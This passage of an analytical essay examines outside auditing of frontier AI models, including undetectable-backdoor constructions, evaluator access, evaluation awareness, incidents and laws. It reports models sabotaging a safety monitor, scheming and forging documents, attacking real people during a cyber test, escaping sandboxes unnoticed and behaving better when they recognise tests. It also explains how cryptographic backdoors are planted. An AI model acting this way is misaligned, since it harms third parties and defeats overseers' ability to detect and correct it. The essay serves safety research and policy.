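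A reviewer may not need a model's internals if the model isn't hiding anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, but did not train them to evade an audit. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one of them made the monitor's detection functions return empty results. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a human researcher reviewed the results for these three models and two benign ones. The researcher identified all five correctly within two hours.

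The automated auditor's report exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its tests had produced clear evidence against the other two, but the auditor lost that evidence when it averaged and summarised thousands of conversations. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the conversations with the worst scores. An outside reviewer who received only the automated auditor's report would have missed those two saboteurs.

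### Seeing the weights and understanding them

Rijmen and Knudsen could work out LOKI97's weakness on paper because they knew what every part of the cipher did. Someone with a language model's weights can reproduce every calculation, but no designer chose the weights individually or gave them meanings. Anthropic's interpretability team writes of large language models in its *Transformer Circuits Thread* that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Researchers can identify some internal features and follow parts of a calculation, but they have no equivalent of the short argument that broke LOKI97.

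Researchers are still working out which units to use when describing a model. A model's basic units are neurons, each of which produces one number, but many researchers thought that individual neurons mixed too many ideas to be useful. They therefore trained sparse autoencoders, additional networks that re-express a model's internal values as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in a model's MLP layers, one of its main components, are already as sparse as the autoencoders' features. They used these neurons to trace which parts of a model cause a given output.

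Analysing neurons directly could make white-box audits faster, because neurons come with the model. The sandbagging blue team did not use sparse autoencoders because training them for each model would have taken too long. But auditors would still have to draw correct conclusions about behaviour from a list of active neurons. In *Pando*, many tools mostly showed which facts the model had read and their values, rather than which facts determined its decision.

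### Backdoors that reviewers cannot detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest developer can hide some backdoors even from a reviewer who has the whole model, so better interpretability would not solve every problem. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it.

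A backdoor is undetectable in their sense if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the altered model from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The results depend on different assumptions and cover different models:

| Backdoor | Models covered | What the reviewer has | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Any classifier | Black-box access | One-way functions exist: functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
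| Random Fourier features | Classifiers with one hidden layer of random cosine features | The full model and its training data | Certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case |
| Random ReLU network | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, a common type of neuron | The full model and its training data | Sparse PCA, finding a faint pattern that affects only a few of many variables, is hard |

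The first backdoor treats one part of every input as a message and another as a digital signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever output the developer wants. Nobody can forge a signature without the secret key, so testers have essentially no chance of triggering the backdoor. Even someone who has seen inputs that trigger it cannot make a new one. But a reviewer with the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it.

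The random Fourier backdoor is hidden from white-box reviewers too. The honest classifier takes an input x, which is a list of numbers, and computes

sign of the sum of wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

Training sets the weights wᵢ, while gᵢ and bᵢ are random. The expression ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in gᵢ and x. A dishonest developer picks the gᵢ from a distribution that looks random but has a secret pattern. Adding the key to x then shifts every ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ by almost exactly a whole number plus one half. A whole-number shift leaves the cosine unchanged, and a shift of one half reverses its sign. For example, cos(2π × 0.1) is 0.81 and cos(2π × 0.6) is −0.81. Every term changes sign, which reverses the classifier's answer.

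Distinguishing these numbers from honestly generated random ones would be as hard as finding short vectors in general lattices. The results Anthropic published in November 2026 do not seem to threaten the assumption that this is hard, since the new quantum algorithm works on structured lattices. The backdoor has a practical weakness, because anyone who sees one altered input next to the original can recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

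Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that a buyer can fail to remove a backdoor by training the model further. They showed how to convert any neural network into one that computes exactly the same function but that gradient-based training never changes, whatever the training objective. The new network has one more layer and is larger by at most a constant factor. They left open whether the two white-box backdoors could survive further training.

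These theorems rule out a general test that would certify every model as free of backdoors, unless the cryptographic assumptions are false. They do not show that any existing language model has a backdoor. The white-box results cover small networks with a random first layer, and modern language models train all their layers. The theorems also assume a developer who hides the backdoor on purpose, so they have little bearing on accidental faults.

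Users can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without finding it, for example by running the classifier on several copies of an input with random noise added and averaging the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this limits the effect of any change to the input smaller than a chosen size. The classifier stays accurate only if the correct answers do not change abruptly between similar inputs. A developer who knows how much noise users add can also design a backdoor that uses larger changes.

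Another way is to verify how the developer trained the model. The developer would have to prove that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and that it did not choose the random numbers, because the white-box backdoors depend only on how those numbers are chosen. Such proofs take considerably more computation than the training. They also require both sides to agree on the algorithm in advance, but a customer who is paying for the developer's expertise may be unable to do that.

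## Outside testing of closed AI models before release

The organisers of an auditing game decide what each auditor may see, but an outside evaluator of a commercial AI model has to negotiate access with the developer, which can refuse. Evaluators have still found serious problems in unreleased models, and some have published disagreements with the companies that gave them access. But they work under tighter limits than the AES reviewers did, and the model may detect that it is being tested.

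### Who the evaluators are

Two of the best-known evaluators are government bodies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in 2023 and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years and examined, among other things, their abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology.

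Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, which ran the AES contest. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, CAISI can test models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. This helps evaluators see what someone who bypassed the safeguards could do. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that testing can take place in classified environments. For the AES contest in the 1990s, by contrast, NIST refused classified entries and published every candidate.

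The US centre has since become less open. By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes it as a tiny division with no permanent leader that has stopped publishing its research.

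The other two evaluators are independent organisations. METR, a US non-profit, measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete on their own and reviews developers' risk assessments. Apollo Research, founded in London, tests models for scheming, which means pursuing an aim while hiding it from the people in charge.

None of the four can stop a release, which is the developer's decision. The White House said on 3 August 2026 that it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House did not disclose the document, the metrics or a starting date. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The AES entrants, by contrast, knew the criteria before they submitted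 their ciphers.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In spring 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release it publicly or use it inside the company. Anthropic published this advice in the system card it released with the model in May.

Apollo had put the model in situations where deceiving people would help it reach a goal. The early version schemed and deceived at rates that Apollo considered too high for any deployment. For example, it tried to forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. The scenarios were extreme, and Apollo acknowledged that the model's efforts would probably have failed in practice.

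Anthropic replied that the version Apollo tested followed harmful instructions far too readily when they appeared in its system prompt, the standing instructions that a business using the model writes. Anthropic said it had since largely fixed this fault, and it released a changed version on 22 May 2025.

Anthropic never released the version that alarmed Apollo, so it did not simply ignore the advice. Early testing is useful because it finds faults while there is still time to fix them. But the model the public received was different from the one Apollo had judged, and the evidence that the fix had worked came mainly from Anthropic's own tests. NIST was free to reject repaired ciphers, but an AI developer usually wants to release the model it has. A reasonable substitute for rejection is to let the evaluator test the repaired version, as OpenAI did with SecureBio in 2026.

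Early tests can also miss behaviour that takes time to appear. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before it let its staff use Claude Mythos Preview widely as an agent. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards, during monitored internal use. The AES reviewers had months to study ciphers whose behaviour could not change, but an AI agent may act differently after hours of work on a real network.

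### METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports

METR's best-documented reviews examine a developer's written argument and the evidence behind it. In 2025 Anthropic produced a pilot report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own against its users' interests. Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible", and that this judgment would hold for future models within certain limits. AES entrants, by contrast, could seek a verdict only on ciphers they had already designed.

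METR (2025) received both redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could check what Anthropic was withholding. It agreed with the overall assessment. It also found that Anthropic's publicly stated reasons justified the redactions on balance, and that the public version marked the redactions accurately. METR notes that both sides revised their documents several times during the exchange. These private revisions probably improved the report, but they make it harder for outsiders to see how strong the first draft was.

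Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR reviewed a version dated 11 February 2026 and a revised one dated 3 March, and published its findings on 12 March. METR (2026) reached these conclusions about the February version:

| What METR examined | What it concluded |
|---|---|
| The claim that catastrophic risk from the model's misaligned actions is "very low but not negligible" | Agreed |
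| The presentation of the evidence | Generally clear, with some gaps in the analysis |
| The reasoning | Several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments |
| Whether Anthropic's alignment assessment would have detected bad behaviour | The main disagreement: the model may have recognised the tests, and the assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour |

METR recommended investigating more deeply both evaluation awareness and whether the model could disguise harmful reasoning. The minor misbehaviour that Anthropic had missed gave METR the impression that there might be more like it.

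METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That was sensible evidence to consider, but it is only available after a release. The review came too late to inform Anthropic's original release decision, and METR's agreement in March doesn't show that it would have agreed in January.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes in an appendix how the review worked. METR also reviewed the section on automated research in a different Anthropic document, the February 2026 risk report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Like the Skipjack panel, METR saw material that its readers could not, but it tried to mark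 where its conclusions depended on that material.

In these reviews METR mostly assessed Anthropic's argument and did not build a complete case of its own. A reviewer working this way can easily find a weak step in the argument, but will probably have more trouble noticing a danger that the developer never considered.

### Claims without numbers

METR thought several of Anthropic's supporting claims were weak but still accepted the conclusion that the risk was "very low". Doing the same for LOKI97 would have made little sense, because one valid attack refuted the designers' figure. "Very low" covers a wide range of probabilities, so that conclusion can lose some of its support without becoming clearly false.

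In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic claims that severe misalignment that widely affects a model's behaviour without the company knowing is "very unlikely". It rates this "unlikely" in two of its four supporting claims and "somewhat unlikely" in the other two. If the four claims rest on separate evidence, together they could justify more confidence than any one of them does. If they share a flaw, such as reliance on tests that the model recognises, they may justify little more confidence than a single claim would. Readers can dispute how Anthropic combines the claims, but they cannot show by calculation that the answer should have been "unlikely".

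A developer that wrote "0.1%" without a way of estimating it would make its judgment look more precise without solving this problem. Developers could do more to say in advance what evidence would change their rating, and by how much. Outsiders could see that Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August, but not by how much.

### Models that recognise a test

The essay *where we are on evaluation awareness* notes that both METR and Apollo encountered evaluation awareness in their reviews. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, Apollo saw no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests. But the model mentioned so often that it might be in a test that Apollo did not think it could learn much without substantial further experiments. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment, and Anthropic released the model without one.

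Researchers measure evaluation awareness in several ways, and their figures are not interchangeable:

| Model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Share of tests it correctly identified as tests | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Share of interactions in which it disclosed this awareness | 2.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Share of runs in one AISI pre-release test in which it considered whether it was in an evaluation | 96% |
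| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Share of Anthropic's audit transcripts in which internal signs of awareness were linked to a choice the model made | 43% |

IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports the Opus 4.6 figures from AISI's testing. They suggest that someone who read only the model's answers would have greatly underestimated its ability to recognise a test. The previous model's figures were 72% for recognition and 11% for disclosure, so recognition rose and disclosure fell with Opus 4.6.

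*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) sets out AISI's findings from pre-release testing. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the 96% figure, which dates from late 2026, for Mythos 5.2 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The figure means that the model considered the possibility of a test in nearly every run, not that it always concluded it was in one or changed its behaviour.

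The possibility that a model recognises a test still weakens a clean result. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models have a hidden harmful tendency, and that a test catches 90% of those that do not recognise it. If none recognise it, the test catches 90, and 10 of the 910 models that pass are harmful, or about 1%. If harmful models recognise the test 96% of the time and then behave well, it catches about 4, and about 96 of the 996 that pass are harmful, or nearly 10%, compared with 10% before the test.

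Repeating the test would help if the model's failures to recognise it were random. In this example, a harmful model would have a 3.6% chance of exposing itself in each run, so 100 independent runs would catch it about 97% of the time. But these failures are unlikely to be random. A model might overlook a test mainly when the situation is too ordinary to offer much chance of serious harm, which would leave the important scenarios almost untested.

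There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 an opportunity to cheat on a task. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but this fell to 7% when peralice added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate went from 57% to 53%.

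This was a few days' work on one rather artificial task, and the researcher called the results very tentative. Fable 5.2 also seemed to exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did when the opportunity was less obvious. Fable 5.2's unusually low cheating rate on the rest of the benchmark may therefore have reflected how well it recognised that type of test, though one experiment is not enough to establish this.

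Anthropic's 43% figure, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, is harder to interpret. Anthropic had an investigator use interpretability tools to look for signs of awareness inside the model, and a judge scored how closely those signs were connected to what the model did. Another forum writer, cheema (2026), objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers cannot correct the other results for awareness.

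One way to measure how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour is to weaken the model's internal signs of recognition and run the test again. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need white-box access for this, particularly when a model recognises a test without writing that it has. The argument is stronger here than for audits in general, because a black-box tester cannot directly see unspoken recognition. However, changing a model's internal values can have side effects, and the altered model differs slightly from the one on sale.

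Evaluators can also read a model's chain of thought, the working it writes before answering, but this check is becoming less reliable. AISI found that, without written working, GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous high of about 6 minutes. 凤凰网 also reports that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has not measured how often models leave content out without being told to.

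### The July 2026 incident

Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. In July 2026 AISI set several models the cybersecurity challenge of retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time. The cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off.

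AISI ran the challenge 122 times. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised actions on the live internet against real people or organisations. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* reports 19 such actions, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. That model took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. Only one of the other 79 runs included any.

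In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. This is strong evidence that the model failed to respect limits, because it acted against real people rather than only describing what it might do.

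AISI then replayed the situation in simulations to find out why it had happened. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though less prominently.

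Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A developer might otherwise dismiss the behaviour because the model apparently believed that nothing was real. The recommendation is right, at least for a model like Mythos 5. If its belief that people are simulated does not depend on good evidence, it could form the same belief about real people outside a test.

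The incident also exposed a failure by the evaluator. AISI's test environment let a model reach people who had never agreed to take part, and no one stopped it in time. Rijmen and Knudsen's analysis of LOKI97 carried no such risk because they did it on paper. AISI has since added real-time monitoring and finer control over network access, and has searched about 40,000 past transcripts for similar behaviour.

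Other evaluators have had comparable accidents. Anthropic describes four incidents during tests built by one outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that might involve internet access and found no other case of similar or greater severity. In another AISI test, which a mistake had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. AISI says this set off a security alert but did no damage.

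A sealed environment makes such accidents less likely, and evaluators need one when they test models with strong hacking skills. It may also make the test less realistic and easier for the model to recognise. Convincing copies of real services can reduce this problem, but they take time to build, and evaluators often lack that time before a launch.

### Permission to test and freedom to speak

Less than two months after AISI discovered the July incident, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to AISI while giving similar US organisations access. It was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model.

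The public evidence doesn't support the idea that Anthropic was punishing AISI for an embarrassing result, although the timing invites suspicion. Anthropic said that the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that the company was working with the US government to widen access. The US had temporarily restricted exports of the previous generation in June. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes the British Cabinet Office as saying that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic. AISI tested OpenAI's Astra that same week, and by November it was testing a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

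METR, an outside evaluator, tested whether Mythos 5.1 could speed up AI research, and its findings agreed with Anthropic's assessment. But a government evaluator with recent experience of the model's predecessor had no access to Mythos 5.1 and no way to require it. Rijmen and Knudsen, by contrast, could analyse LOKI97 without its designers' agreement.

An evaluator may also have to limit what it publishes. AISI's December findings include a test in which models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. A newer model escaped unnoticed in 32% of the runs where it tried, but AISI gave only its code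 name, DERWENT, and did not disclose its maker. Publishing the result this way is better than withholding it, but customers cannot use it to compare products.

METR has had unusually deep access at OpenAI, and in October 2026 it reported gaps in the system OpenAI was using to monitor its own AI agents. In late August, METR had published a detailed report on its investigation of a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

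On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said an investigation had found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no more specific reason.

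The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and he believes OpenAI fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They also wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

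Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while helping an evaluator for good reasons, and a company has legitimate secrets to protect, including details that would help attackers. Outsiders cannot judge the case without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. METR depends on employees' answers when it investigates a company, and employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less.

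## Laws and proposals for giving outside reviewers access

If AI developers had to publish their models in full, as AES entrants published their ciphers, outside reviewers would not need anyone's permission to test them. But a model's weights are the working product, and people can misuse them as soon as they have a copy. Publishing a cipher harms nobody, because the specification only describes a way of protecting data. The attack on LOKI97 exposed no messages because nobody was relying on the cipher.

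### The case for keeping weights secret

Much of what protects the public from a closed model runs on the developer's servers. Someone who has the weights can run the model without request classifiers or account monitoring, and can remove the model's own refusals with a little retraining. The developer can't undo any of this. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted the files publicly, and Meta had no way to recall them. Developers also have a commercial motive to keep weights private, because a rival or foreign government that obtains them gets the result of a very expensive training run for almost nothing.

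Publishing a way round a safeguard carries a similar risk. The attack on LOKI97 needed 2^56 plaintexts, so hardly anyone could have used it, but a jailbreak can be copied by anyone with an account on the day it appears. This problem is easier to manage, though, because a developer that hosts its own model can block a jailbreak for every user at once. A reviewer who reports it privately and publishes a few weeks later therefore avoids most of the danger. Delay helps much less with open-weight models, which anyone can download, because a fix doesn't reach the copies people already have.

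These are good reasons not to publish the weights of the most capable models, but weaker reasons to refuse inspection, because a reviewer can study weights without taking them away. Secrecy also spares developers embarrassment, and it can hide a known weakness from users, as it did with TEA1.

Unlike a cipher that follows Kerckhoffs's principle, a model that is safe only behind its developer's classifiers would not stay safe if its weights leaked. The claim that its safeguards work therefore depends partly on the company's computer security, which reviewers ought to examine too.

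Open-weight releases show that full publication can work for less dangerous models. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) reports that this version still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" threshold in both areas. Outsiders can run the same kind of test on the published weights. Full publication is a poor fit for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates "Critical" in cybersecurity. Publication also doesn't guarantee that anyone competent will look, as NIST found when some AES candidates received no security comments.

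### Legal protection for researchers

AI companies generally forbid users from bypassing safeguards, so a researcher who tries may lose their account or face a lawsuit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposes two voluntary commitments for companies. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research in the public interest if the researcher follows established practice for disclosing security flaws. A technical safe harbour would stop the company from closing the researcher's account.

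These commitments would let reviewers publish freely and would widen the pool of skilled attackers, both of which helped the AES reviewers. They would not give anyone access to the model's weights or the power to stop a release.

In 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide at their "sole discretion" whether a researcher was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider it most important that companies not have this power. Developers can fairly reply that a person seeking help with a weapon would also claim to be a researcher. A university or an independent panel could partly answer that objection by registering researchers in advance and hearing appeals.

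Legal protection is the cheapest of the middle routes, since a company mainly has to change its terms and pay a few people to handle disputes. It is fairly well established in computer security, where many companies publish disclosure policies. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account, and it's unclear how much AI safety testing counts as security research.

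### Supervised access to weights

A developer can let reviewers work on its premises or servers without releasing the model's weights. The reviewers bring their own tests and take away only the results. This would allow much of the inspection that a cipher's specification allowed the AES analysts, although experiments with planted flaws suggest that seeing a model's internals helps only sometimes.

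Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in autumn 2026 for companies to take in embedded evaluators with "employee-like access". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to this and begun working with such evaluators. The government could also host evaluations. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* points out that federal agencies have classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing environments that no private company can replicate. An evaluator with classified information about real attackers could design better tests but could publish less about them.

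The technology for supervised access already exists. Using it requires expert staff, the developer's engineering time, and computing power, especially if reviewers need to retrain a large model. It also reduces reviewers' independence, because embedded evaluators work on the company's equipment, among its employees, and the company may see which tests they run. The Skipjack panel worked at the NSA in a similar way and got the right answer, but the public had to take its reasoning on trust. Unless the contract lets evaluators publish, or at least announce that the company has blocked a finding, supervised access may produce little that outsiders can use. It also gives evaluators no power to stop a release.

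### Independent audits

Two audits can differ so much that the word "audited" means little by itself. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels, with auditors more confident in their conclusions at each higher level. The lower two are closest to current practice:

| | Level 1: limited assurance | Level 2: moderate assurance |
|---|---|---|
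| Time | Typically a few weeks | Months at least |
| Subject | One AI system | One or more systems, and the company's practices |
| Access to the system | Several model versions and settings through an API | Partial access to internals; samples of training and testing logs; freedom to remove and examine every safeguard |
| Access to the company | A limited amount of non-public information | Unredacted safety arguments, records of decisions, past incidents and staff interviews |

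The levels would give the parties some agreement on how much confidence a clean result justifies, which AI reviews mostly lack. If a model had passed only at Level 1, readers would know that the auditors had a few weeks and probably never saw the model's internals. The levels do not define what counts as failure or give the auditor any say over release.

An audit lasting several months could easily finish after the company has replaced the model. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and its successor in November. This is a good reason to audit a company's practices as well, because they change more slowly.

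Level 1 resembles existing testing, but nobody has much experience of repeated, deeper audits. Payment is also awkward, because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can switch to a more lenient one the next year, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire external auditors by 31 December, and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews. These are goals of an accord with the Trump administration. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding". The deadline was agreed on 3 December, which gives the companies four weeks to choose auditors. The quality of the audits will depend on terms they negotiate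 later.

### Proof that the tested model is the deployed one

AES reviewers knew that every copy of a candidate cipher was the same. With a closed AI model, the public has to trust that the company sells the same model the evaluator tested. Cryptography could provide a way to verify this.

The simplest step is to publish a hash of the weights. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it is practically impossible to alter the file without changing the hash. An evaluator can compute the hash during testing and compare it with the one for the released model. But a customer sees only answers, so the company also has to show that a particular answer came from the weights with that hash. There are two main ways to do this:

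- Some recent processors and AI chips can sign a statement of which software they are running. This costs little speed, and the hardware is already on sale. Its weakness is that the developer may control the machine. In 2025 the researchers behind an attack called TEE.fail extracted signing keys from server processors with equipment costing less than $1,000.
- A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. It doesn't depend on trusting the hardware, but it is slow. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. That may be tolerable for spot checks on small models, but customers expect answers in seconds.

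A trusted party with a reference copy of a model can also statistically compare the copy's answers with those of the service being checked. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) did this for 31 services selling access to Meta's open-weight Llama models and found that 11 gave answers distributed differently from those of Meta's published weights. The test costs little to run, but for a closed model only the developer or an evaluator with the weights could run it.

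None of these methods shows that a model is safe. The product also includes classifiers, system prompts and the rules that route requests between models, so the proof would have to cover those too. Developers have good reasons to change a model after testing. A published hash would have shown that Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4 concerned a different version from the one Anthropic released, but not whether Anthropic had fixed the fault.

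### What the law requires

US state laws mostly require developers to publish information rather than open their models to inspection. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*, it concerns catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than fifty deaths or more than a billion dollars in damage. Developers must publish a safety framework, update it every year, and publish a transparency report before they release or modify a frontier model. The framework must cover independent assessments and the protection of unreleased weights. The law gives outside reviewers no right to inspect a model and no power to stop a release.

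SB 53 also protects certain employees who report dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. Outside evaluators are not on that list, so the law would not clearly protect an employee who talked to METR.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. The act gives independent reviewers no access to internals and no veto.

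The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The auditors will presumably see confidential records, but it won't be clear how deeply they examine the models, or how much the public learns, until the audits begin. An annual audit is also poorly suited to stopping a particular release.

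The European Union has the strongest inspection power now in force. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers (The Next Web, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*). The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. But the experts act for the Commission, and confidentiality rules limit what they may publish. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so companies can dispute how far these powers apply before release.

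The US federal government has no comparable statute, but it has intervened in model releases. In its August blueprint, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), wrote that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Third Way's *Check Before Launch* criticizes officials for lifting export restrictions on an Anthropic model without explaining the decision or saying what had changed to make the model safe. The think tank argues that unpredictable intervention slows innovation and could let more dangerous models through if politics decides the outcome. NIST, by contrast, published its reasons for rejecting AES candidates.

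### Proposals in the US Congress

Three bills, none of them law as of December 2026, would give the federal government explicit powers over frontier models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

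| Bill | Who would examine the model | What could become public | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | What the government chose or had to release | The Commerce Secretary, if a model seemed unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | At least the fact that a released model had approval | The government, because every advanced model would need approval |
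| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | A redacted annual audit report | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of these proposals with support from both parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the outline on 19 November. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release. The earlier testing matters because some of the worst behaviour has appeared during internal use. Federal employees can already be prosecuted for disclosing trade secrets without authority, so these evaluators would need clear permission to publish findings themselves.

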